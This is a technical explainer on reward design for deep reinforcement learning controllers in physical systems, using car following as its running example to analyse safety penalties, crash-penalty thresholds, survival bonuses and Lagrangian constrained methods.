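# Reward design for deep reinforcement learning controllers in physical systems: safety penalties, tracking error and the side effects of shaping

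## From control requirements to a reward function

Reward design turns the requirements on a machine into one number per time step, called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to control the machine by trying out actions, while a training algorithm adjusts the network to maximize the total reward. Engineers have applied this method to cars, robot arms, quadrotors, electric drives and the magnetic coils of a fusion device. In all of these applications, the reward is the only information about the machine's purpose that the training process receives, so a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" affects training only if the reward reflects it. If the reward ranks two behaviours in the wrong order, longer training tends to produce the wrong one more reliably.

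### Feedback control

In a control system, the plant is the thing being controlled, such as an engine, a water tank or a car. The controller acts on the plant through actuators such as valves, motors and brakes, and sensors send back measurements. The controller computes its next command from the tracking error, which is the difference between the measured value and the desired value, or set-point.

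A controller's commands change the measurements, which in turn change its later commands. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, call this mutual influence feedback, and their early engineering example is the centrifugal governor of the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine and brings the balls back together. The governor does this without advance knowledge of the load on the engine. An open-loop controller, which issues a fixed sequence of commands regardless of the result, cannot adjust to an unknown load in this way. Åström and Murray also warn that feedback can cause oscillation and runaway behaviour, and can let sensor noise into the system.

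Suppose an operator raises the set-point for the water level in a tank from 1 to 2. While the level climbs, the system is in its transient. The settling time is how long the level takes to enter and stay within a narrow band around the new set-point, and the steady-state error is the tracking error that remains afterwards. *Generate Reward Function from a Model Verification Block*, a worked example from MATLAB's developer MathWorks, sets numerical limits for such a step. The level must cover 80% of the step within 2 seconds, must not overshoot by more than 10%, and from 5 seconds onward must differ from the set-point by no more than 2% of the step height.

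### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes the same loop in different terms. MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems Applications* maps the controller to the policy and everything else to the environment, including the plant, the set-point, the sensor noise and the subtraction that gives the tracking error. At each time step, the policy receives an observation (the measurements available to it) and returns an action (the command to the actuators). The environment then advances one step, and the reward function assigns a number to the outcome.

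Training maximises the return, a sum of rewards over time, so a policy can score well by accepting a poor reward now for better ones later. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, define the return from time t as

R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

up to the end of the run. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each further step into the future. For a controller that acts every 0.1 s with γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 10 seconds ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 20 seconds ahead for 13%.

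The return of an action emerges only later, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic learns from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. Its estimate Q for the present state s and action a should equal the reward that follows plus γ times its estimate for the next state s′ and the action the policy μ would take there:

Q(s, a) = r + γ·Q(s′, μ(s′))

Each training step narrows the difference between the two sides and then moves the policy towards actions with a higher estimated value. The reward affects the policy only through the critic, so errors in the critic's estimates carry over into the policy.

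Two algorithms recur in experiments on controllers. Lillicrap and colleagues introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy with continuous outputs by following the gradient of the critic's estimate over stored transitions. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, which alternates between collecting new experience and making several update passes over it. Its clipped objective removes the incentive for large changes to the policy.

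### The quadratic cost of classical control

Control engineers were condensing requirements into one number well before deep learning. The standard case is the linear-quadratic regulator, which Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, take as a bridge between the two fields. The plant is linear, s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·a(t), the target is s = 0, and the controller minimises

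Σ ( sᵀQs + aᵀRa )

over all future time. Here Q and R are weight matrices of the designer's choosing (this Q has nothing to do with the critic's). With a single state and a single command the expression shrinks to q·s² + r·a², a price on being away from the target plus a price on control effort. Reverse the sign and the cost is a reward.

But in the classical version, the optimal cost-to-go is also a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady fall certifies that the system stays near its target. The cost-to-go is the total future cost under the best controller, and it falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. Vernade and colleagues point out that the optimal controller therefore also stabilizes the system. A learned controller whose reward is the negative of the same cost has no such certificate, for several reasons.

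Discounting can make the optimal cost-to-go rise from one step to the next. With a discount factor γ, the cost-to-go changes by minus the cost of the step plus (1 − γ) times the cost-to-go of the next state. This second term is small when γ is near 1, but it is positive, and the cost-to-go rises wherever the step's cost is smaller. The discount is used mainly to help the controller learn. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) compared DDPG with model predictive control, which at every step uses a model of the plant to optimise the commands over a future window, applies the first command and then repeats the process. They gave both controllers the same cost but discounted it only for DDPG, at 0.99, because deep reinforcement learning usually needs a discount factor below one to converge.

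Training also runs in finite episodes, whereas the classical sum has no end. The episodes of Lin and colleagues lasted 20 seconds, so an offset that would persist for an hour on a motorway lowers the learner's reward for only a few seconds. The end of an episode can also distort the incentives. In *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the pitch of a small helicopter testbed with a reward of minus the absolute pitch error. Their set-up ends the run if the beam tilts to 90 degrees. Because the reward is never positive, the controller could get a higher total by tipping the beam over early than by completing the run. The set-up removes this incentive by multiplying the last reward by the number of steps remaining.

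Using neural networks in place of exact functions also removes the guarantee of convergence, as Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge. Lin and colleagues trained three times, got a slightly different policy each time, and kept the best. Over 75 starting situations, its average cost was 5.8% above a benchmark from an optimiser that had the exact model and planned each whole episode at once. The excess grew to 17.2% when the car started 10 to 20 metres too close, since training had covered only 5 metres either way. In a detailed vehicle simulation where the model was badly off and the lead car followed a standard highway cycle, model predictive control had a 52.2% higher cost than the learned policy. An average excess of 5.8% is small, but it doesn't show how the excess is distributed. It could come from slightly rough control throughout or from a small spacing error that persists.

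Finally, the classical regulator computes its policy from A and B, while DDPG has to learn its policy from samples. Lin and colleagues used a million time steps, about 28 hours of simulated driving, which took 37 minutes to run on a desktop computer. Training on physical hardware can't be sped up in this way. Schäfer and colleagues also trained from scratch on the real testbed and needed 200,000 steps, more than five hours at their sampling rate, to reduce the average pitch error to 4 degrees. A penalty therefore shapes the policy only if the controller encounters the situations where it applies during training, or situations similar enough for the networks to generalise from.

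### A car that follows another

Car following is small enough to write out in full. A car follows a lead car that drives at constant speed, and its controller sets the acceleration. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, define the safe distance as d0 + h·v, where d0 is a standstill gap, v the speed of the following car and h a time headway of 1 second. At 25 m/s the safe distance is therefore 25 metres plus d0. The gap error is

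e = actual gap − (d0 + h·v)

which is positive when the car hangs back too far and negative when it is too close. Three equations describe the motion:

- rate of change of e = (lead speed − own speed) − h·a
- rate of change of the relative speed = −a
- rate of change of a = (u − a) / 0.4 s

The gap grows at a rate equal to the relative speed, while the safe distance grows by h metres for every metre per second the follower gains, which gives the term h·a. The acceleration a follows the command u with a lag of 0.4 s, meaning that 0.4 s after a sudden change in the command, a has made 63% of the change. In an earlier version of the model, Lin and colleagues used a lag of 0.1 s, which they had identified from a detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius, so numerical results from the two papers are not directly comparable. The policy observes e, the relative speed and a, and issues a command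 between −3 and 2 m/s² every 0.1 s. Wang and colleagues start the follower 5 metres too far back, with the lead car travelling 5 m/s faster.

A plausible specification has three requirements. The gap never falls below the safe distance. The gap error is small once the car has settled. The acceleration changes smoothly, because passengers feel jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A first reward then puts a price on gap error, command and jerk, in the quadratic form of Wang and colleagues:

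r = −[ ⅓·(e / 15)² + ⅓·(u / 2)² + ⅓·(jerk / 12.5)² ]

The divisors make the terms dimensionless. Fifteen metres is larger than most gap errors, 2 m/s² is the strongest acceleration command, and 12.5 m/s³ is the largest jerk the commands can produce, which occurs when the command jumps from −3 to 2 m/s² and passes through the 0.4 s lag. The weights of one third are less well justified. Lin and colleagues, whose cost has the same three terms, chose equal weights "without a specific purpose". They also used penalties very close to absolute values instead of squares, because squaring penalises small errors so lightly that learned policies tend to leave a small steady-state error.

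| Requirement | Kind | Where it appears in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gap never below the safe distance | A "never": a single violation is a failure | No term of its own; the gap-error term covers it only indirectly |
| Small gap error after settling | A limit: a bound that holds from some moment on | The gap-error term, from the first step |
| Smooth acceleration | A preference: smoother is better, with no fixed bound | The command and jerk terms |

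The reward has no term for the requirement that matters most for safety. Worse, the set-point e = 0 lies exactly on the edge of the forbidden region, and squaring the error discards its sign. A car that settles 10 centimetres too far back therefore earns the same reward as one that settles 10 centimetres too close, though only the first meets the specification.

The sum also puts every term on a single scale, and the resulting trade-offs are easy to overlook. One time step at 5 metres too close adds a penalty of ⅓·(5/15)², or about 0.037. One time step with the command at full braking adds ⅓·(3/2)², or 0.75. A tenth of a second of hard braking is therefore penalised about as much as two seconds spent 5 metres inside the safe distance. The best policy may still brake, since the return includes the larger errors that would follow if it did not, but the formula does not make keeping the safe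 distance mandatory. The divisors also act as weights. Lin and colleagues divide the command by the braking limit of 3 m/s², and using that divisor in the squared term would cut the penalty for full braking by more than half without changing any weight. They deliberately left hard constraints out of the problem, arguing that deep reinforcement learning could not guarantee them, and put limits into the cost function as soft terms. A separate penalty for being too close is the obvious fix, but gains in other terms can still outweigh it.

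The limits on the command are easier, because the designer can bound the output of the network and needs no reward term for them.

A weighted term is the right way to express a preference, and sometimes it barely increases the tracking error. The helicopter controller of Schäfer and colleagues applied an average of 21.5 volts, out of a possible 24, when its reward counted only pitch error. A modest penalty on voltage variation cut the average to 4.3 volts, while the pitch error rose only from 3.05 to 3.08 degrees. Many policies probably track about equally well but use the motors very differently, and a reward without the extra term gives no basis for choosing among them.

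### Rewards from existing specifications

Companies that already run classical controllers have their requirements in machine-readable form, and software can convert them into a reward function. MathWorks' *generateRewardFunction*, part of its toolbox since 2021, takes a model predictive controller and generates editable code for a reward function. The code sums the weighted squares of the output error, the command and the change in the command, adds a penalty for every value outside its limits, and returns the negative of the total. Limits that the original controller treats as constraints therefore become penalties. In the published example, the penalty is 1 for breaking an output limit and 10 for breaking a command limit. For the car, the gap would be an output, so an engineer who kept those weights would penalize an out-of-range command ten times more heavily than driving too close.

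MathWorks calls the resulting reward function "a starting point for reward design" and lists its limitations. The function uses only current values, so it omits the original controller's prediction window, and it does not support weights or limits that vary over time.

The tool can also start from a step-response specification like the one for the water tank. That reward contains only penalties, so any level inside the permitted band earns the maximum reward of zero, even if it stays 2% of the step away from the set-point permanently. This accurately represents a limit, but differs from the car's reward, which penalizes every centimetre of error. The bands change at 2 and 5 seconds, so the reward function takes time as an input, but the policy in the example observes only recent set-points and the level error, not the time. The car has the same problem if a requirement applies only "after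 settling". Before training, MathWorks edited the generated code by hand, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 and replacing a fixed penalty per violation with one that grows with the square of the excess. The controller trained on the edited reward kept the simulated tank within its bounds.

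## Penalising violations of the safe distance

The car's reward still has no term for its most important requirement, that the gap never fall below the safe distance. The natural fix is a penalty, a negative reward that applies when the car is too close. Engineers have written this penalty in several forms, which give the car quite different incentives just outside the limit, just inside it and close to contact. The penalty must also be large enough, and the minimum size is known exactly for one version of the problem.

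### Forms of the penalty

The simplest penalty is a constant c for every time step in which the gap is below the safe distance. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a simulated car on a three-lane highway with penalties of this kind. One applies when the car breaks a minimum-gap rule, and another when a neural network predicts that the car will break it within the next few steps. A constant penalty is the same whether the car is ten centimetres or ten metres too close, so when a breach is unavoidable, the controller has an incentive to end it quickly but no direct incentive to keep it small.

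A second form grows with the depth of the violation. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an exponential term, which Baheri and colleagues later combined with their fixed charges. With d for the gap and D for the safe distance, it is

r = exp( −(d − D)² / (10·D) ) − 1 when d < D, and 0 otherwise

For D = 40 metres, the penalty is 0.0025 at 1 metre inside the limit, 0.22 at 10 metres, 0.63 at 20 metres and 0.98 at contact. The curve is steepest about 14 metres inside the limit, where one more metre adds 0.043, and nearly flat at both ends, with the last metre before contact adding only 0.004. The function therefore barely penalises small breaches, and a car that is already dangerously close reduces its penalty very little by backing off slightly.

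The speed term in the same reward has a similar shape, exp(−(v − v_des)²/10) − 1, where v_des is the desired speed, and Nageshrao and colleagues weight the terms equally. Driving 3 m/s below the desired speed incurs a penalty of 0.59, the same as driving 19 metres closer than a 40-metre safe distance. The car may therefore earn more reward by closing up on a slower car if that lets it hold its speed a little longer.

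A third form uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Das and Won (2021), in *SAINT-ACC*, a cruise-control system trained in a traffic simulator, use

r = log( TTC / TTC* ) when TTC is below the threshold TTC*, and 0 otherwise

The term comes from an earlier controller, which set the threshold at 4 seconds. With natural logarithms, the penalty is then 0.69 at a TTC of 2 seconds and 1.39 at 1 second. Unlike the exponential term, it rises steeply near contact, growing without bound. However, the TTC is defined only while the follower is faster than the lead car, so a car travelling 2 metres behind another at exactly the same speed receives no penalty. The term discourages fast approaches but can't replace a penalty on the gap itself.

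Das and Won found that a lower threshold gave faster traffic but more near-collisions, which they defined as gaps under 2.5 metres while the follower was still closing in. They trained a second network to choose the threshold based on traffic conditions. Its reward again used fixed penalties: 1 for a false alarm, 2 for a missed near-collision and 10 for an actual collision. On a highway with an on-ramp, their system had 17.5% fewer near-collisions on average than the earlier controller. The two systems also used different measures of traffic efficiency, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

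The last form is a single penalty at the moment of a crash, after which the episode ends. Both highway-driving papers from 2019 end the episode at a collision. The car then collects no further reward, which is a punishment only if its future rewards would have been positive overall.

The table compares the forms for a car that closes at 5 m/s, with a safe distance of 40 metres.

| Form | Gap of 41 m | Gap of 39 m | Gap of 1 m |
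|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge c per step | 0 | −c | −c |
| Exponential depth term | 0 | −0.0025 | −0.98 |
| Time to collision, threshold 4 s | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Single charge P, episode ends at contact | 0 | 0 | 0, then −P once at contact |

### Why the penalty should start outside the limit

None of these terms rewards the car for staying 1 metre outside the limit rather than exactly on it. Whether the car ends up inside, on or outside the limit depends on the rest of the reward.

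Suppose another reward term increases by g for every metre the car moves closer. Near the limit, the exponential term is almost exactly quadratic, and with D = 40 metres the penalty for a breach of δ metres is about δ²/400. The total reward peaks where the slope of this penalty, δ/200, equals g, which is at δ = 200·g. For g = 0.01, the car settles 2 metres inside the safe distance. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces the breach to 20 centimetres, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. If g exceeds 0.043, the steepest slope of the exponential curve, the unweighted penalty is too weak to stop the car from moving closer at any distance.

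A fixed penalty avoids this problem because it applies in full as soon as the car crosses the limit. If the penalty exceeds anything the car could gain by following more closely, the best position is exactly on the limit, which satisfies the specification but leaves no margin for error.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured the effect of a collision penalty on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars. The policy did not observe the pillars and learned where they stood only through the reward. Each step inside a pillar incurred a penalty of 0.2, and every step incurred a penalty of 0.05, which discouraged detours. The arm learned to pass the pillars with 9.6 mm of clearance. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining the policy, the arm reached its goal without a collision in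 only 9.5% of attempts.

Raising the penalty hardly helped. With a penalty of 5 per step, 25 times the original, the clearance was 9.9 mm. With a penalty of 10, it averaged 17.3 mm, but only 2 of 10 training runs kept a success rate above 50% with the widest pillars. The larger penalty did reduce the collision rate under the training conditions, from 6.5% to 1.0%. Hao tested no penalty above 10 and does not rule out that a larger one would produce a margin.

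What worked was a quadratic penalty that began 80 mm outside the pillar:

r = −1.5·( (80 − clearance) / 80 )² for clearances from 0 to 80 mm

The clearance rose to 47.9 mm, and the success rate with the widest pillars rose to 89.4%. The arm settled well inside the 80 mm zone, as expected from the calculation for the car, but this zone was outside the real obstacle. With this margin, however, paths became about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached its goal in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 99.0% without the extra term.

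With the same approach, the car's depth penalty starts before the car reaches the safe distance. If it starts 5 metres early and g is again 0.01, the car settles about 2.75 metres outside the safe distance. The set-point also has to move outward, because the original gap-error term pulls the car towards exactly the safe distance.

### When a penalty works like a prohibition

Penalising failure was long a rule of thumb. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, a finite penalty on failure gives the same optimal behaviour as an outright ban. Their result concerns the best possible controller and does not establish whether training will find it.

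They assume that the plant is deterministic, so the same command in the same state always has the same outcome, and that the reward is bounded. The designer specifies a failure set, the states that the plant must never enter. Failure is permanent, and the plant receives no reward afterwards. For the car, failure is contact with the lead car.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A state outside the kernel can look harmless. For example, a car that closes on the lead car at 15 m/s and can brake at no more than 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to match the lead car's speed, ignoring the 0.4 s lag. If the gap is 37 metres, the car will crash about 4.4 seconds later even under full braking. Massiani and colleagues also assume that, from any state outside the kernel, the plant fails within T steps whatever the controller does.

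They then compare two optimisation problems. The constrained problem is to find the controller with the highest return among those that never fail from any state in the kernel. The penalised problem allows every controller but subtracts a penalty p from the reward at the step of failure. Because of discounting, a failure t steps ahead reduces the return by p·γᵗ.

A safe controller never incurs the penalty, so changing p does not affect its return. A controller that leaves the kernel must fail within T steps, so it loses at least p·γᵀ, measured from the moment it leaves. As p grows, the return from leaving falls without limit. At some finite p, this return drops below the worst return that an optimal safe controller gets anywhere in the kernel, and leaving is then never the best choice. The best controller is therefore safe, and because safe controllers incur no penalty, it also solves the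 constrained problem. Any larger penalty has the same result. Massiani and colleagues call the corresponding table of best achievable returns a safe value function.

The quadratic term lacks this property. Its penalty is tiny for small violations, so some small violation remains worthwhile at any weight. The theorem also fits Hao's finding that a large collision penalty reduced collisions without creating much clearance, because the solution of the constrained problem may run along the edge of the kernel if the rest of the reward is higher there.

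### How large the penalty has to be

Massiani and colleagues give an explicit threshold. In discrete time it is

p* = [ R_out·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. R_leave is the highest reward for any step that does not end in the kernel, R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that does, and V_min is the lowest return of an optimal safe controller from any state in the kernel. The formula is generally conservative because it combines the worst case of each quantity. Engineers rarely know these values exactly.

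Suppose safe driving costs 0.1 per step for ever. At γ = 0.99, its return is −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. A crash ends the episode and stops all cost. Suppose also that the crash comes T steps after the last moment at which the car could have avoided it, and that those T steps cost nothing. Crashing then has a return of −p·γᵀ, and safe driving is better only if

p > 10 / γᵀ

The car above needs 5 seconds of full braking to lose a closing speed of 15 m/s. That is T = 50 steps of 0.1 s, so the penalty must exceed about 16.5. A heavy vehicle that can brake at only 0.5 m/s² would need 30 seconds to lose the same closing speed, so T = 300 and the penalty must exceed about 204.

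The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the steps after a crash becomes unavoidable carry no penalty. If each of those steps also carried a penalty of 0.1, crashing would spare the car penalties only from the moment of contact, and the threshold would be 10 for any T. An approach without penalties is realistic, though. In the highway reward of Nageshrao and colleagues, a car at its desired speed in its desired lane receives no penalty until the gap falls below the safe distance, even if it is already closing too fast to stop.

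The discount factor affects the threshold in two opposing ways. The next table keeps the reward lost by driving safely at 0.1 per step and the reward lost during the doomed phase at zero.

| Discount factor | Return of safe driving | Threshold for T = 50 | Threshold for T = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | 194 | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 0.99 | −10 | 16.5 | 204 |
| 0.999 | −100 | 105 | 135 |

A low discount factor γ gives little weight to a distant crash, while a high one gives more weight to the future negative rewards that a crash would cut off. These effects depend on the horizon in seconds, so the calculation has to include the control rate. Nageshrao and colleagues used γ = 0.9 with one decision per second. Their discount over 5 seconds is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, almost the same as 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 for γ = 0.99 at ten decisions per second. Speeding up the control loop without adjusting γ shortens the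 horizon and may push an adequate penalty below its threshold.

Massiani and colleagues show both effects with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time as it drives to a goal at one end, but it can also drive off the other end. A badly designed reward gives it +1 per unit of time while it falls, and the penalty applies when it hits the ground. The theoretical threshold for the penalty is exact in this case. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time constant of 1, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 39 if it takes 3.

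Their second example shows how the task reward itself can raise the threshold. A simplified satellite has a radial thruster and must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the equilibrium orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. If the reward is 1 anywhere near the right altitude, regardless of speed, the threshold rises to 111, because the satellite is rewarded in some states where it is moving too fast to recover. With a third reward, which penalises high speed and thruster use, the threshold is 136, because this reward also penalises states that are still safe. Both thresholds are for γ = 0.6, which makes distant failures count for very little.

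Rewards that are positive inside the kernel and negative outside it never raise the threshold. The car-following reward from the previous section is unfavourable by this standard because all its terms subtract from the reward, even when the car is driving safely.

An earlier penalty can be much smaller. If the penalty applies as soon as the car leaves the viability kernel, the factor 1/γᵀ disappears and the threshold in the example falls to 10 for every T. With a lead car at constant speed, the car has left the kernel when the gap is smaller than the closing speed squared divided by 6, which is the distance needed when braking at 3 m/s². Baheri and colleagues penalise predicted violations, which serves a similar purpose without an explicit formula for the kernel.

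### Rewards that make crashing attractive

With a crash penalty of 5, the optimal policy for the same car is to drive into the lead car at the first opportunity. Although this penalty is fifty times that of a normal step, an immediate crash gives a return of −5, which is better than the −10 for a lifetime of safe driving.

The critic introduces this preference during training. A crash has no next state, so the critic's target is the final reward alone, with future return counted as zero. When rewards can only be negative or zero, zero is the best possible future return. Schäfer and colleagues removed the same weakness from their helicopter testbed by scaling up the final reward.

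Another remedy is to add a constant bonus b to the reward at every step before a crash. The car receives this bonus indefinitely unless it crashes, so the effect is identical to adding b/(1 − γ) to the crash penalty, or 100·b at γ = 0.99. In the example with T = 50, a bonus of 0.2 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 20, which exceeds the threshold without any explicit crash penalty.

Common test environments differ in the reward they give on the step that ends an episode. *SafeExplorer* (2026) documents this reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. HalfCheetah deducts 1 on the terminating step. The task with the four-legged Go1 robot never lets the reward fall below zero and gives 0 for the step on which the robot falls. Ant still gives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small penalties for control and contact. Ant therefore has no penalty for failing, and the only deterrent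 is the loss of future bonuses, which are worth up to 99 at γ = 0.99. If an engineer copied Ant's termination rule into the car's all-negative reward, this deterrent would disappear because there would be no future bonuses to lose.

Two training failures in the literature fit this pattern, though neither proves it. In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without the margin term the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao's main reward penalises the arm at every step for time and for distance from the goal, so if the preliminary reward did the same, an early collision would have cut off those penalties. Before the arm had discovered the bonus for reaching the goal, colliding may have been the best outcome it had experienced. Hao made collisions non-terminal for the main experiments. Nageshrao and colleagues report that training without their safety check always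 resulted in collision, which they attribute to unguided exploration. An incentive to end the episode early could also explain it, because every term of their driving reward is zero or negative, but their parameter table does not list the collision penalty.

Survival bonuses can also fail, because a policy can collect them without doing the task. In *Viability of Future Actions*, a follow-up to the 2021 theorem, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states. Some policies hopped forward as intended, while others stood still and collected the bonus for being healthy. The car might similarly stay far behind the lead car, so the gap-error term has to be large enough relative to the bonus to influence the policy.

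### Violations that the car can undo

A crash fits the theorem's definition of failure quite well, but a breach of the safe distance does not, because the car can drop 2 metres below the limit for a second and then fall back to a safe distance. Massiani and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that the result extends to such cases if the penalty also outweighs whatever the controller can gain after the failure, which discounting keeps finite. Their 2025 analysis covers recoverable failures formally.

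Ending the episode at every breach would make the original theorem apply to the car, but it would interfere with learning. Lin and colleagues started their training episodes with gap errors of up to 5 metres in either direction. Episodes that started too close would end immediately, so the policy would get no practice in opening the gap again. If each step in breach is penalised instead, the total penalty for a breach has to be compared with the reward lost by avoiding it.

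Under the command term of the first reward alone, a car closing at 6 m/s incurs a penalty of 20 × 0.75 = 15 if it brakes fully at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds. Braking half as hard for 4 seconds removes the same closing speed with a penalty of only 7.5, because the term is quadratic, but the car ends up 6 metres closer. If it spends 2 seconds below the safe distance as a result, the breach lasts 20 steps, and the penalty per step must exceed 7.5/20, or about 0.38, for full braking to earn the higher reward. A shorter breach needs a higher penalty per step, above 1.5 if it lasts half a second.

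It therefore makes sense to treat the two kinds of failure separately. A per-step penalty can start slightly outside the safe distance, with a component that grows with the depth of the violation. A much larger single penalty can apply at contact, where the episode ends. The calculation with 10/γᵀ then sets the size of the crash penalty, and the reward lost by braking sets the size of the per-step penalty.

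### Disturbances, random actions and imperfect critics

Real lead cars brake without warning. If the designer can bound the disturbance, for example by the lead car's hardest possible braking, the viability kernel can be replaced by a smaller set of states from which the controller can stay safe under any disturbance within that bound. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to this set. But if the set is empty, as it can be with unbounded noise, every policy carries some risk and sometimes incurs the penalty. The size of the penalty then determines how heavily risk counts against the other reward terms, and they expect the penalty to distort the optimal behaviour.

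A penalty is also a poor way to specify an acceptable level of risk, as they show with a small example. A controller can stay in a safe state for no reward, or earn 1 for a move that leads straight to failure. With γ = 0.1 and a permitted discounted risk of 0.01, the best permissible policy makes the move with probability 0.1. No penalty p makes that policy the only optimal one. If p is below 10, the optimal policy always makes the move, and if p is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same return, so a learning algorithm could settle on any of them. Limits on risk need constrained methods that treat the limit separately from the reward.

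Some algorithms add randomness deliberately. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method, gives the policy a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, weighted by a setting called the temperature. The policy then gives every action some probability, including those that lead to failure. Massiani and colleagues showed in 2025 that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly in this case. However, a large enough penalty can make the probability of each unsafe action as small as desired, and above a finite threshold the most likely action is always safe. This weaker guarantee is still useful because engineers usually deploy the most likely action after training. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a strong enough entropy bonus overcomes any fixed penalty.

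The entropy bonus can also produce a margin. Near the limit fewer actions are safe, so a policy that avoids failure has less room for randomness there and loses part of the bonus. In one experiment, a pendulum was rewarded for leaning towards 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it, and received a penalty of 90 for falling past 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and withstood more noise in their actions, even though they were trained without such noise. They also scored lower on the task. For the car, this would mean keeping a longer gap than it would if trained on the tracking reward alone.

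The last assumption, an exact value for every state, fails in all deep reinforcement learning. The proof relies on the penalty lowering returns outside the kernel without changing those inside. A neural critic shares its weights across all states, so a large negative value outside the kernel can affect its estimates inside. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this setting.

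With a crash penalty of 1,000, a 1% error in the estimated value of a crash is 10, which equals in magnitude the entire discounted return from driving safely forever. The difference between good and mediocre car following may be a few hundredths per step, and the critic has to resolve it with the same network that estimates the value of a crash. Large penalties can also discourage exploration near the limit, where the car has to operate. A larger penalty never does harm in the exact theory, but Massiani and colleagues consider the smallest sufficient penalty the better choice for a learned critic. Penalising danger early keeps the smallest sufficient penalty low.

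## Enforcing the safe distance with constraints and filters

Engineers rarely know in advance how large the penalty for driving too close should be. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this problem by keeping the limit separate from the reward and adjusting the weight on violations during training. A safety filter leaves the reward unchanged and uses a model of the car to correct the policy's commands.

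### The constrained problem

The constrained problem uses two signals. The reward r measures how well the car does its task, and the cost c counts violations. For the car, c is 1 at every time step with the gap below the safe distance and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the expected sums of reward and cost over an episode, and d is a limit chosen by the engineer. The theory calls this a constrained Markov decision process.

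Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements should take this form. An engineer can't tell before training which penalty weight will produce a given level of safety, but the limit d is in the units of the specification. With episodes of 200 steps, or 20 seconds, d = 5 allows the car an average of half a second per episode below the safe distance. Ray et al. also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is doing. Critics object that an engineer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward. The cost above, for example, ignores how far the car falls below the safe distance, as a constant penalty does.

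### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and look for a balance point of

J_r − λ·(J_c − d)

The policy maximises this expression while λ minimises it. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes and average their total cost to estimate J_c.
2. Update the policy in the usual way, with r − λ·c as the reward.
3. Add η·(J_c − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

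The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls otherwise, so the engineer no longer has to work out the penalty per step. With d = 5 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.4 if the car spends an average of 45 steps per episode too close, and falls by 0.03 if the average later drops to 2 steps. λ settles when the average cost equals d, or at zero if the reward alone keeps the cost below the limit.

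If training converges, the car meets the limit on average over episodes. An average of 5 can mean half a second of violation in every episode, or one episode in forty spent entirely below the safe distance. The policy will also violate the safe distance as much as the limit allows if driving too close improves the reward.

If d is set to 0 to forbid all violations, J_c − d is never negative, so λ can never fall. If violations stop, λ stays constant, and the method has in effect found a large enough fixed penalty. Such a penalty exists for crashes under the assumptions of the finite-penalty theorem. If exploration keeps causing violations, λ grows without bound. Small positive limits cause a milder version of this problem. With d = 5, λ can fall by at most 0.05 per update but can rise by up to 1.95, so an overshoot takes many updates to reverse.

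*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) proposes a competing method and criticises the multiplier for reacting only after a violation, adjusting slowly and oscillating. That method includes a penalty that starts before the limit is reached, much like Hao's 80 mm zone around the pillars.

In some problems the oscillation never dies out. In the earlier example where the best permissible policy takes a risk one time in ten, a multiplier swinging around the critical penalty of 10 would make the policy alternate between too risky and too cautious. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, but acknowledges that plain gradient steps fail to converge on a comparable example and recommends constrained methods tailored to the problem.

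The Lagrangian method doesn't make training itself safe either, because it learns about violations by committing them.

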